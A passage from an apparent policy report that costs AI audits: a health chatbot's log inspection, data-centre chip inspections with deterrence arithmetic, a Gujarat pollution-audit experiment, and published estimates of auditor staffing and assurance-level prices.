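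The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a reasonable caution, but how much it matters depends on what the assessors find. Restricted access is better for exposing faults than for showing that there are none. If Transluce shows that OpenAI's tests miss many deceptive answers, the finding will be useful even though nobody on the team could read OpenAI's Slack messages, but if it finds no problem, readers will learn little about the tests and models it wasn't allowed to examine.

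An assessor who publishes the limits of an assessment at least lets readers judge a favourable result. The chatbot's auditor should likewise list every file the company withheld and any claim the auditor could not check without those files.

### The price of inspecting the chatbot company

Suppose the chatbot company has logs of its current version and lets the auditor choose 2,995 conversations from them at random. With assumed prices, the inspection costs:

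| Item | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 assessor days | $1,000 a day | $20,000 |
| 2,995 log reviews by clinicians | $10 each | $29,950 |
| 10 days of company staff time | $1,000 a day | $10,000 |
| Total | | $59,950 |

The 20 days cover agreeing on terms, checking whether the logs are complete, drawing the sample, interviewing staff and writing the report. The total excludes the cost of lawyers, vetting and a secure room. The auditor would invoice $49,950, and the company would bear the other $10,000.

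The trial with new patients would cost $134,875, or $74,925 more than using existing logs. Using the logs saves $44,925 in payments to participants and $40,000 in preparation, but adds $10,000 for the company's staff. It also saves time, because the conversations already exist. Reading them at five minutes each would take one clinician about 31 working days, or four clinicians about eight.

The saving grows with the size of the test because each additional conversation costs $10 with logs and $25 with new patients. The larger plan, which allows up to 12 dangerous conversations in 19,400, would cost $224,000 with logs and $545,000 with new patients. A larger sample of logs also puts nobody in danger, unlike a larger trial.

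An AI grader could reduce the price further. If clinicians checked only 150 conversations, as in the simulated test, and the grader cost at most $1 per conversation, the inspection would cost no more than $34,495. That is also the price of the simulated test, but the inspection would use messages from real patients.

Visits often take longer than planned, as the one to OpenAI did. If both the assessors and the company's staff needed three times as long, the inspection would cost $119,950, still less than the trial. The auditor can reduce the risk of a delay by asking for a small sample of logs before the visit and checking whether they include the chatbot's version, the date and the whole conversation.

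### What selective logs would do to the result

The inspection is cheaper than a trial only if the logs represent what patients experienced. A company might remove bad conversations to deceive the auditor, but logs can also become incomplete by accident. For example, the company's lawyers might move conversations that led to complaints into a separate file, or its software might delete a patient's history when the patient closes an account.

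Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 conversations in 1,000, twice the claimed rate. If the logs are complete, a random sample of 2,995 conversations has about a 0.25% chance of including no dangerous ones. If nine out of ten dangerous conversations are missing from the logs, that chance rises to 55%. Reading more of the same logs wouldn't help, because the rate in them is only about 0.2 in 1,000, below the claimed 1 in 1,000.

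Even a small gap in the logs matters for such a strict claim. If the auditor knows nothing about 1% of conversations, all of them could be dangerous, which would put the true rate at 10 in 1,000 or more. To support the claim without assumptions about the missing conversations, the auditor has to account for more than 999 in every 1,000. If 1 conversation in 2,000 were missing, the auditor would have to show that the rate in the remaining logs was below about 1 in 2,000. That would take about 6,000 clean conversations and add about $30,000 to the price.

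Selective logs can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. If the company saved only the conversations that patients complained about, and these were 1 in 20 conversations, the rate of dangerous advice in the logs could be up to 20 times the true rate. To correct for this, the auditor would need the total number of conversations, saved or not.

The auditor can check for missing records in several ways. The number of logs for each day should match other counts, such as those on bills from the company that hosts the chatbot. The engineers who manage storage can explain when the software deletes a conversation, and conversations mentioned in the complaint files should still be in the logs. The auditor, not the company, should then draw the sample.

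Testers could check the records more directly by creating some of them before the visit. They could use ordinary accounts to hold 100 conversations with the chatbot and complain about 50 of them, which might take two days and cost $2,000. If the company had removed 10% of the conversations that led to complaints, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of the 50 was missing. If it had removed only 1%, the chance would be about 39%, so the check is good at detecting large gaps but not small ones.

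If the logs fail these checks, the auditor can still use them to look for faults, but shouldn't treat a sample without faults as confirmation of the claim. The company would have to pay for a trial with patients or start keeping complete records and wait for new logs. A chatbot with 300,000 conversations a day would produce enough for the inspection within minutes, but the auditor should collect them over several weeks so that the sample includes nights, weekends and less common complaints.

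## Costing the inspection of data centres and deciding how often to inspect

Inspectors may have to visit data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, to check claims about hardware. A company may tell a regulator that it owns 50,000 of these chips, which are specialised processors that train and run large models. A government may promise other governments that nobody on its territory is training a model above an agreed size. The health chatbot's auditor doesn't need to visit a data centre, because the company's claim is about conversations. A country can have hundreds of data centres, so the budget depends on how often inspectors go as well as on the price of each visit.

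### Which claims need a visit

Inspectors can count the chips at a site and compare their serial numbers with the company's list. They can sometimes check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that setting up several dozen such servers and maintaining them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

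Finding out what the chips are used for is much harder, because a chip looks the same whatever it computes. A power meter can show that a site is doing a lot of computing, but Ansari points out that it can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and memory use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

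*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check how chips are used. Engineers could add devices to existing data centres to intercept the data that chips exchange or measure the chips' power use. Both methods need more research before anyone can rely on them. Security features built into the chips could reveal more, but owners might have to replace chips that lack them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they work only if someone tells the truth or tells a lie that inspectors can detect.

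In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think that governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but that rules about what data centres compute might become verifiable only after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring equipment in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that all sides had checked and trusted to analyse the confidential results.

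Of the six verification methods that Ansari rates, only physical inspection is fully deployable now, but it is labour-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. Better devices would not remove the need for visits, because someone would still have to check that the devices are present and that nobody has tampered with them.

### The steps of a visit

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts the procedures of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. The operator first declares its chips, their serial numbers and the purpose of each room. Inspectors then count the chips in the server rooms and search the rooms that supposedly contain none. Others watch the exits so that staff can't move chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it.

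Next, the inspectors choose serial numbers at random, and the operator has to show them the chip with each number. A rule that chips must stay at a site for a minimum period stops the operator from claiming that a missing chip was moved out the day before. Between visits, cameras can watch the doors, and seals can show whether anyone has opened a storage room. Seals suit stored chips better than working ones, because staff would have to break the seals on working chips for every repair. If the numbers don't match, the inspectors ask for an explanation and may return at short notice.

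The random check works like the test for rare failures. If M chips are missing from a list of N, the number that inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of finding at least one gap is:

n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N) ≈ 2.3 × N ÷ M

Suppose a country has 200 data centres with 50,000 chips each, or 10 million in all, and a forbidden training run would need 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to check about 2,300 chips, or 12 per site. That is only 0.023% of the total, and the percentage would be the same in a country with ten times as many chips.

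### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Baker compared the burden of its inspections, which most governments accept, with that of inspecting AI data centres.

| Measure, per year | Nuclear inspections | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | About 2,900 | 100 to 1,000 large sites to cover |
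| Items examined | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| World economic output lost to interruptions | 0.002% | 0.006% |

He concluded that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be lower than or roughly similar to the nuclear cost. By "roughly similar" he means less than ten times larger, so inspecting data centres could still cost much more. He warns that these are extremely rough calculations, not robust predictions.

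The nuclear item count combines 25,000 seals with an assumed 250 items at each of 560 facilities. For AI, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of 2.5 billion in the world. He chose the 2.5 billion figure, which was far above what factories were producing, to make the comparison harder for AI.

To estimate lost output, he assumed that inspections stop each nuclear facility for two days a year, and that nuclear energy makes up 0.4% of the world economy. For AI, he assumed that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day, and he deliberately exaggerated the loss by treating AI chips as the whole world economy. The two days are a guess, and if nuclear facilities lost only half a day, the AI figure would be more than ten times the nuclear one.

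The comparison covers only the inspections. It leaves out the cost of developing and making chips that inspectors can verify, any computing power that the verification uses, and the damage if secrets leak. Baker also assumed that inspectors could measure the output of chip factories without stopping production. If they couldn't, he says, costs could be much higher.

### What has changed since 2023

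The number of data centres is the most outdated part of the estimate. Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres, and an analyst who said the number had doubled in five years. Companies have since built many more, some of them far larger. But the conclusion would hold even if the number grew a lot. In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 verifications at 1,367 sites, or 2.3 per site. At the same rate, there would have to be about 13,700 data centres to require ten times as many visits as the IAEA made.

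The number of chips to check depends on the world's total, not on how many buildings hold them, so larger sites matter less than they seem to. Baker's figure of 2.5 billion also allows for growth in that total.

The result is much more sensitive to the number of chips needed for a violation. Baker used Google's PaLM model as a guide, which trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. According to a figure Ansari cites, the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, so the largest training runs now need more chips and are harder to hide. Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. If 1,000 chips were enough for a violation, inspectors would have to check ten times as many chips as in Baker's strictest case. By his method, interruptions would then cost 0.06% of world output, almost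 30 times the nuclear figure.

Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that they will, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though such models are small by current standards. Baker's conclusion therefore still looks reasonable for rules about very large training runs, but not for rules that a company could break with a few hundred chips in each of several warehouses.

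### What existing inspectorates spend

Baker's comparison doesn't give the price of an inspection. For prices, a planner can look at inspectorates that publish their budgets or fees.

In 2023 the IAEA had a regular budget of €162 million for inspection work and €28 million in extra contributions, and its staff spent 14,302 days in the field. The total of €190 million works out to about €13,300 per field day, or €60,600 per verification. In 2020 it had €172 million and its staff spent 12,767 days in the field, which works out to €13,500 per day, or €60,200 per verification. The averages were similar even though the pandemic had forced inspectors to spend 2,362 days in quarantine.

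These averages overstate the cost of adding one more visit, because the budget also pays for laboratories, satellite images and analysts at headquarters. They also leave out what governments and plant operators spend to prepare for inspectors and work with them. Costs vary widely between countries. The IAEA (2025) estimated that its additional checks in Iran cost €10.4 million a year, equivalent to about 6% of the €171.4 million allotted to verification worldwide in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). If an AI agreement included a country that others strongly distrusted, the average cost per visit would be a poor estimate of the cost there.

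The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills power companies for its staff's time. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate at $337 an hour, or $2,696 for an eight-hour day. To calculate the rate, the commission adds the pay of the staff who do the work to the cost of support staff and general overheads, subtracts some receipts, and divides by the hours of direct work. It expects each employee to do 1,481 hours of direct work a year, so one inspector costs about $499,000 a year.

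The rate excludes the cost of outside contractors, which the commission generally bills separately, and of the power company's own staff. It also covers only part of what the industry pays, because the commission expects to collect $630.6 million in annual fees on top of $188.2 million in fees for specific services. The rate rose from $318 mainly because the commission lost about 121 direct staff positions and had to spread its overheads over fewer hours, so the rise does not mean that inspectors earn more. A new AI inspectorate with few inspectors would also have few hours over which to spread its overheads.

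At $2,696 a day, the 20 assessor days in the chatbot inspection would cost about $54,000 instead of $20,000. Two resident AI assessors, working the commission's standard hours, would cost about $1 million a year, twice the earlier estimate. The $1,000 a day assumed so far may be reasonable for a person's pay, but it is probably too low to cover an organisation's full costs.

Distance also adds to the price. The US Food and Drug Administration charges makers of generic medicines an annual fee for each plant. For the 2027 fiscal year, a domestic plant that makes active ingredients will pay $39,680 and a foreign one will pay $15,000 (38%) more, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. This is a yearly charge, not the price of an inspection, so calculating a daily rate would require knowing how often inspectors come and what else the fee supports. The domestic fee fell by 8.9%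 from the year before, but that doesn't mean the cost of inspections fell by the same proportion.

The difference between foreign and domestic fees also reflects politics. The FDA has proposed raising it from $15,000 to $25,000 starting in 2028, and Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's GDUFA IV commitment letter supports onshoring of generic drug manufacturing* presents the increase as support for production in the United States. A planner should therefore use the $15,000 as a reminder to budget for travel, not as an estimate of travel costs.

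### The price of one visit

Suppose a visit to one of the 200 data centres takes 20 person-days, including preparation and the report, and that inspectors check 12 chips.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 20 person-days at $2,696 | $53,920 |
| Company staff | 10 days at $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Lost computing | 12 checks, each idling 100 chips for a day, at $2 per chip-hour | $57,600 |
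| Total | | $121,520 |

Only the inspectors' daily rate comes from a real inspectorate. The 100 idle chips are Baker's assumption, and the other prices and quantities are invented for the example.

Lost computing is the largest item, although it is less than 0.01% of what the site would earn from its chips in a year at the same price. The loss depends heavily on how inspectors check a chip. If they had to stop only the eight chips in that chip's server, the loss would fall to $4,608 and the visit would cost $68,528. An inspectorate could therefore save more by improving the check than by sending fewer people.

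### Why inspectors can skip most sites

Visiting all 200 sites every year would cost $24.3 million. If the aim is to make cheating unprofitable, the inspectorate can visit far fewer, as long as no company knows whether its site will be next.

Let G be what a company gains by cheating and F everything it loses if inspectors catch it, including any of the gain that the authorities take back. If inspectors visit each site with probability q and always detect cheating when they come, the company expects to lose q × F. Cheating doesn't pay when:

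q × F > G

Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $20 million to a company that would lose $100 million if caught. To deter the company, the probability of a visit has to be above 20%. Visiting 41 of the 200 sites, chosen at random each year, would be enough and would cost about $5 million.

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed "costly state verification", in which one party knows the facts and the other can learn them only by paying for a check. In his model, the second party decides whether to pay based on what the first reports. An inspectorate can likewise visit a site more often if, for example, its electricity use is too high for the number of chips it declares.

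The choice of sites has to be unpredictable. If inspectors visited every site once every five years on a published timetable, they would make 40 visits a year, almost the same number, but each company would know it had four years to cheat. Baker also recommends short notice and random timing, to make inspections more efficient and prevent cover-ups.

### When inspections miss things or penalties are small

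Inspectors don't always detect cheating. If they do so with probability d, the condition becomes:

q × d × F > G

If a company in the example has secretly moved 10,000 of its 50,000 chips elsewhere, a random check of 12 chips has a 93% chance of including at least one missing chip, so inspectors need 43 visits a year instead of 41. If the company had moved only 1,000, the chance would be 22%, and inspectors would have to visit more than 90% of the sites or check more chips at each.

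A company that keeps all its chips in place but uses them for a forbidden purpose is harder to catch. If each visit had a 25% chance of detecting the misuse, inspectors would have to visit more than 160 sites. Monitoring equipment that raised the chance to 50% would halve that number and save about $9.7 million a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that each year. If the chance were below 20%, even yearly visits to every site wouldn't deter the company, and the inspectorate would have to improve its methods before hiring more inspectors.

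Small penalties cause the same difficulty. If the law limited the company's loss to $15 million, the company could cheat, get caught every time and still make $5 million. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If the company in the example had only $30 million, inspectors would have to visit more than two-thirds of the sites, even if they always detected cheating at the sites they visited. Legislators can raise the loss without raising the fine, for instance by letting a regulator confiscate chips or withdraw a licence.

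Enormous penalties may not be a reliable way to save money on visits. In theory, a $2 billion penalty with visits to only 1% of sites would just balance a $20 million gain from cheating. But an inspector could mistake a record-keeping error for a missing chip, and a court might refuse to ruin a company over such an error. Inspectors should therefore budget for a second visit before anyone imposes a penalty.

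### Sending inspectors where cheating pays most

Inspectors should visit sites more often where the gain from cheating is larger. Suppose 20 large data centres could each gain $60 million from a forbidden run and the other 180 could each gain $10 million, with the same $100 million loss if caught. To deter the large sites, a single inspection rate would have to be above 60%, or more than 120 visits a year across all 200 sites. With separate rates, the inspectorate would need just over 12 visits a year to the large sites and just over 18 to the others, about a quarter as many in total.

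The IAEA already varies its effort in a similar way. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its analysts work out the routes by which each country could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. The IAEA checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. When it introduced the latest version of this method, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost every country and rose slightly in a few.

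The IAEA also makes fewer visits by combining several checks in one trip and by monitoring sites remotely. In 2023, 165 facilities sent it data this way. It has begun to use AI to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing them. Cameras would be easy to install in data centres, but the owners might object to what else they could record.

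### Where random visits are not enough

The deterrence formula assumes that a company weighs its gains against its losses, but a government that believes it is in a race for military advantage might accept almost any penalty. Random visits also leave most violations undiscovered for a while. If one of 200 sites is breaking the rules and inspectors visit 41, they have about an 80% chance of missing it that year, however careful their checks are. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but not for a violation that could cause a catastrophe. Baker notes that the IAEA takes a full inventory every year at most of the 700 or so facilities under its safeguards, even though visiting a random sample would be cheaper.

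Inspectors who choose from a list of declared sites will never visit a secret one. This was the main weakness of early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite being inspected, and governments then gave inspectors much stronger powers.

An AI inspectorate would need other ways to find hidden data centres, such as satellite images, records of chip sales, electricity data and tips from employees or intelligence agencies. It would also need the right to visit suspected sites at short notice and a budget for these visits. Ten such visits a year, at $121,520 each, would add about $1.2 million to the $5 million for random inspections, not counting the cost of searching for the sites.

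## Why audit costs are hard to measure, and how to check an estimate

Stein and colleagues couldn't get the average cost of an audit in each industry, so they ranked audits by invasiveness instead. A client trying to judge a quote for an AI audit has the same difficulty. Few real prices are available for comparison, so the client has to rely on experts' guesses, staff numbers from other industries, rough price estimates and official forecasts of what new laws will cost. Some of these differ by a factor of ten or more, but simple arithmetic can show which are least credible.

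### Why the figures are missing

Auditors and AI companies rarely publish their terms. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments usually take place under confidential, one-off contracts that regulators and the public seldom see. Neither side gains much by disclosing them. Publishing a fee would help the auditor's competitors undercut it, and the company might have to explain why it paid so little.

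Even a published fee would be hard to compare with others, because an audit can range from a week of benchmark tests to months of work inside a company. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes Hugging Face's list of cost drivers: technical expertise, legal expertise, knowledge of the setting where people use the system, data preparation and computing. Audits need different mixes of these, so two honest auditors could charge very different amounts.

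An audit fee also leaves out donated work, free computing such as OpenAI's credits to METR, and the audited company's staff time, which companies seldom record.

Auditors also reuse their tools. Suppose $20,000 of the $34,495 simulated test went into software and patient cases that the auditor could use for ten clients. The auditor could report a cost of $34,495 for the first client and $14,495 for each of the others, or split the $20,000 evenly and report $16,495 for each of the ten. Either method is honest, but a reader who sees only one figure can't tell which the auditor used.

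### What a low price bought in Gujarat

A price can also be low because the auditor skipped the work. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor has to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared what pollution audits cost with what factories paid for them. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and both factories and auditors said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

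The state already had rules against this. It could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories still chose and paid their auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business.

With the state regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

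| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

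Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better firms. Factories audited under the new system then polluted less, although almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

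Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. The higher fee alone probably wouldn't have worked. An auditor who started taking the measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an honest audit was still slightly less profitable than a faked one had been under the old fee. Without the repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. Reported pollution also jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

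The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted two years in one state, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

Pollution is also easier to measure again than an AI system's behaviour. The colleges typically repeated a measurement ten days after the audit, and an AI company might have changed its model by then. But saved conversations don't change, so a second group of clinicians could reread 20% of the chatbot's 2,995 logs for $5,990, a tenth of the cost of the inspection.

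The experiment also suggests checking a low quote against the minimum cost of the promised work. If clinicians read every log, their reviews alone cost $29,950, so a client offered the whole inspection for $20,000 should ask who will read them. There may be a good explanation for the low price, such as a charitable grant or an AI grader, but the client needs to know it before relying on the result.

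### Asking experts how much work an audit takes

In early 2024, Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people and weeks it takes to audit one advanced model. Eleven replied: three from AI companies, three from regulators, three from non-profit organisations and two from universities. They estimated the work needed then and the work that might be needed one to three years later if the risks proved critical. The table shows the second set of estimates, using this report's assumed labour cost of $1,000 a day and a month of 20 working days.

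| Work | Staff and time | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1 to 3 people for a week | $5,000 to $15,000 |
| Benchmarks that people run by hand | 2 to 5 people for a week | $10,000 to $25,000 |
| Tests of the company's cybersecurity | 2 to 5 people for a month | $40,000 to $100,000 |
| Adversarial tests by experts | 10 to 100 people for a month | $200,000 to $2 million |

The estimates for benchmarks are narrow enough to use in a budget, but the estimate for adversarial tests, 10 to 100 people for a month, is too wide. Tests for dangerous tendencies, studies of how people use a model, and studies of its wider effects all have the same range. Such different jobs are unlikely to need exactly the same staff, so the range looks more like a shared round number than four separate estimates. All four together would cost $800,000 to $8 million per model.

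Stein and colleagues present the ranges as 80% confidence intervals, but eleven experts are too few to show whether the true figure would fall inside them 80% of the time. The experts warned that the amount of work depends on how much software already exists, how new the ability under test is, and how deeply the auditor investigates. Some worked for organisations that carry out or undergo audits, which gave them both useful experience and an interest in the answer.

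Recent projects offer a partial check on the estimates. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, which is within the range for demanding tests. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took perhaps three person-months, well below that range. The estimates count only labour, but the computing for that investigation was probably worth several times as much as the labour. An auditor who uses the 2024 figures today should budget for computing separately, and may need fewer people because AI agents can now do more of the reading and programming.

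### Counting auditors in other industries

Stein and colleagues also estimated staffing by comparison with an established industry. They divided the number of government staff who audit that industry by its revenue in billions of dollars, then applied the ratio to an American AI industry that they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Comparison | Government audit staff | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry |
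|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio devices | 8 | $33.5 billion | 0.24 | 6 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.54 | About 160 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.58 | About 340 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | About 720 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, as published | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.67 | About 1,670 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, recalculated | 36 | $0.36 billion | 100 | 2,500 |

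The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cost of about $499,000 per inspector, the medical-device figure implies a budget of $80 million a year, and the published nuclear figure implies more than $830 million.

The nuclear row also contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion in revenue gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the published 66.67, which would be correct for 24 staff or for revenue of $0.54 billion. The count of 36 is also doubtful, because only 12 of the 36 support the cybersecurity programme. The other 24 work on fitness-for-duty rules and on exercises that simulate attacks on a plant. Counting only the 12 cybersecurity staff would lower the estimate for the AI industry to about 830 auditors.

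A larger problem is that the revenue figures aren't comparable. For medical devices and aircraft, Stein and colleagues used sales of the products under audit. For nuclear plants, they used sales of cybersecurity products to the plants. That market is tiny, so the number of auditors per billion dollars looks huge. If they had used the plants' electricity sales, and these were $30 billion a year, 36 staff would be 1.2 per billion dollars, or 30 for the AI industry. The nuclear comparison can therefore support almost any estimate from 30 to 2,500. The power-grid row has the same weakness.

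The radio-device row seems to divide American staff by worldwide sales. Using only the 29% of sales that Stein and colleagues attribute to the United States would more than triple the result, from 6 to about 21, though the absolute change is small.

Government staff numbers also depend more on who does the auditing than on how much work it takes. Stein and colleagues counted two government employees for the annual reports of public companies, in a market worth $145 billion. Private firms do those audits, and the count excludes their staff.

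The estimates depend as much on the size of the AI market as on the comparison. If revenue rose from $25 billion to $100 billion, every estimate in the table would quadruple, even if the same few companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue does not necessarily follow the demand for audits.

A more sensible estimate starts with the number of audits. If six companies each release four major models a year, and each model needs all four of the demanding tests in the experts' estimates, the testing would take 960 to 9,600 person-months, or a year's work for 80 to 800 people. This is consistent with Stein and colleagues' conclusion that a public body in a country like the United States may need hundreds of auditors. But the range is tenfold, like the experts' estimates it is based on, so a government should hire in stages and record how long the first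 audits take.

### Prices for four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues give the most specific published prices for AI audits. They priced the four depths of audit described earlier, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and which range from limited to very high assurance.

| Level | Length and method | Example of a conclusion | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
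| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal records and interviews, including repeats of some company tests | The company followed its own rules before this release | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no hidden training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including tests of hardware for tampering | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

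Brundage and colleagues consider these prices very uncertain and don't break them down, but a reader can roughly check each one by converting it into working days. At $1,000 a day, the price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for 300 to 600 person-days, or five to ten people for three months. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate of $2,696 a day, it would pay for two to four people for the same period. Brundage and colleagues expect one organisation or a small team to do the audit, so the price is plausible, but half or twice that price would also be plausible.

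The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre gave NTIA a similar figure, "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. This is weak confirmation, because business groups have a reason to emphasise the expense, and NTIA cites the estimate among the arguments against mandatory audits. Another group told NTIA that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Both could be right, because $500,000 is a small expense for a company that spends billions on AI but could ruin a small maker of health chatbots.

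The prices for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are less reliable than the others because nobody had carried out an audit at either level when Brundage and colleagues published them in January 2026. They also gave both levels the same price, although AAL-4 adds several independent teams, surprise inspections and the destruction of some hardware samples to look for tampering. There is some experience with AAL-1, as Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. Itemised bills for a few such reviews would be more useful than more estimates.

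Audit prices may not fall as auditors gain experience. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable tools to make audits cheaper, but they think auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the consequences of missing a problem grow.

The chatbot budgets are much lower than the AAL prices because they cover one claim about one product. An inspector who reads the chatbot's logs learns almost nothing about the company's other systems or its security, so $59,950 does not buy the equivalent of a $300,000 audit.

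### Where costs are public

Some industries publish audit prices. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose what they pay their auditors, so investors can compare the fee with those of similar companies. EU law requires the organisations that certify medical devices to publish their standard fees, and Stein and colleagues used one such price list as their source on how audits of medical software work. The list alone could not show average costs, because the total also depends on how many days each device needs.

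Neither kind of disclosure covers the audited company's own effort or shows whether the fee was enough for proper work. Duflo and colleagues could spot the problem in Gujarat because they had both the prices factories paid and an estimate of what the measurements cost.

California has only forecasts of audit costs, but it will soon have thousands of audits to learn from. Rules that took effect in January 2026 require certain businesses to have their cybersecurity audited every year. According to Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026), auditors must examine how well the protections work and cannot rely on written policies alone. The first audits are due by April 1, 2028, for companies with more than $100 million in revenue (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

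The forecasts start with a guess about how many businesses the rules cover. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that 25,167 businesses would need a cybersecurity audit. It had no database of these businesses, so it counted 24,667 with more than about $28 million in revenue, assumed that all of them handle enough personal data to need an audit, and added 500 registered data brokers. The agency acknowledged that its estimate would be too high if some of the larger businesses handle too little data to need one.

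The total cost depends on what the rules require. The agency's ten-year estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion when the agency narrowed the rules' scope, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Both figures also cover rules on risk assessments, automated decisions and privacy notices, so dividing either by 25,167 would not give the price of an audit.

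The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* also estimates that a typical business would pay $6,058 to $65,312 at the start and $20,431 a year for ten years, or at least $210,000 in all. If all 52,326 businesses affected by the rules paid this much, the total would be at least $11 billion. That is more than twice the document's official total of $4.8 billion, which averages about $9,200 a year per business. The totals probably differ because many of the businesses have to follow only some of the rules.

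The statement's comparison with other options appears to put the cost of a less strict alternative, with fewer audits, at $7.8 billion, which is more than the cost of the rules the agency adopted. That figure probably dates from before the agency narrowed the rules. Anyone who uses an official forecast should check that all its numbers describe the same version of the law.

California could replace these forecasts with real data at little expense. Businesses must already certify each year that they have completed an audit. If the state also asked on the certification form for the auditor's fee and the number of days the auditor and the company's staff spent, it could soon publish typical costs by business size without naming anyone.

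### Comparing the three chatbot budgets

The health chatbot's auditor can choose from three budgets. Each depends on the number of conversations, which is 2,995 for a claim of fewer than 1 dangerous conversation in 1,000 and 299,572 for fewer than 1 in 100,000. As before, all prices are assumptions, and the chatbot fails a test if any conversation is dangerous.

| Test | Fixed cost | Cost per conversation | Claim of 1 in 1,000 | Claim of 1 in 100,000 |
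|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations | $30,000 | About $1.50 | $34,495 | $479,362 |
| Inspection of the company's logs | $30,000 | $10 | $59,950 | $3,025,720 |
| Trial with patients | $60,000 | $25 | $134,875 | $7,549,300 |

The $1.50 per simulated conversation is $1 to hold and grade it, plus an average of 50 cents for clinicians, who check about 1 in 20 conversations at $10 each. The fixed cost of the inspection includes $10,000 for the company's staff.

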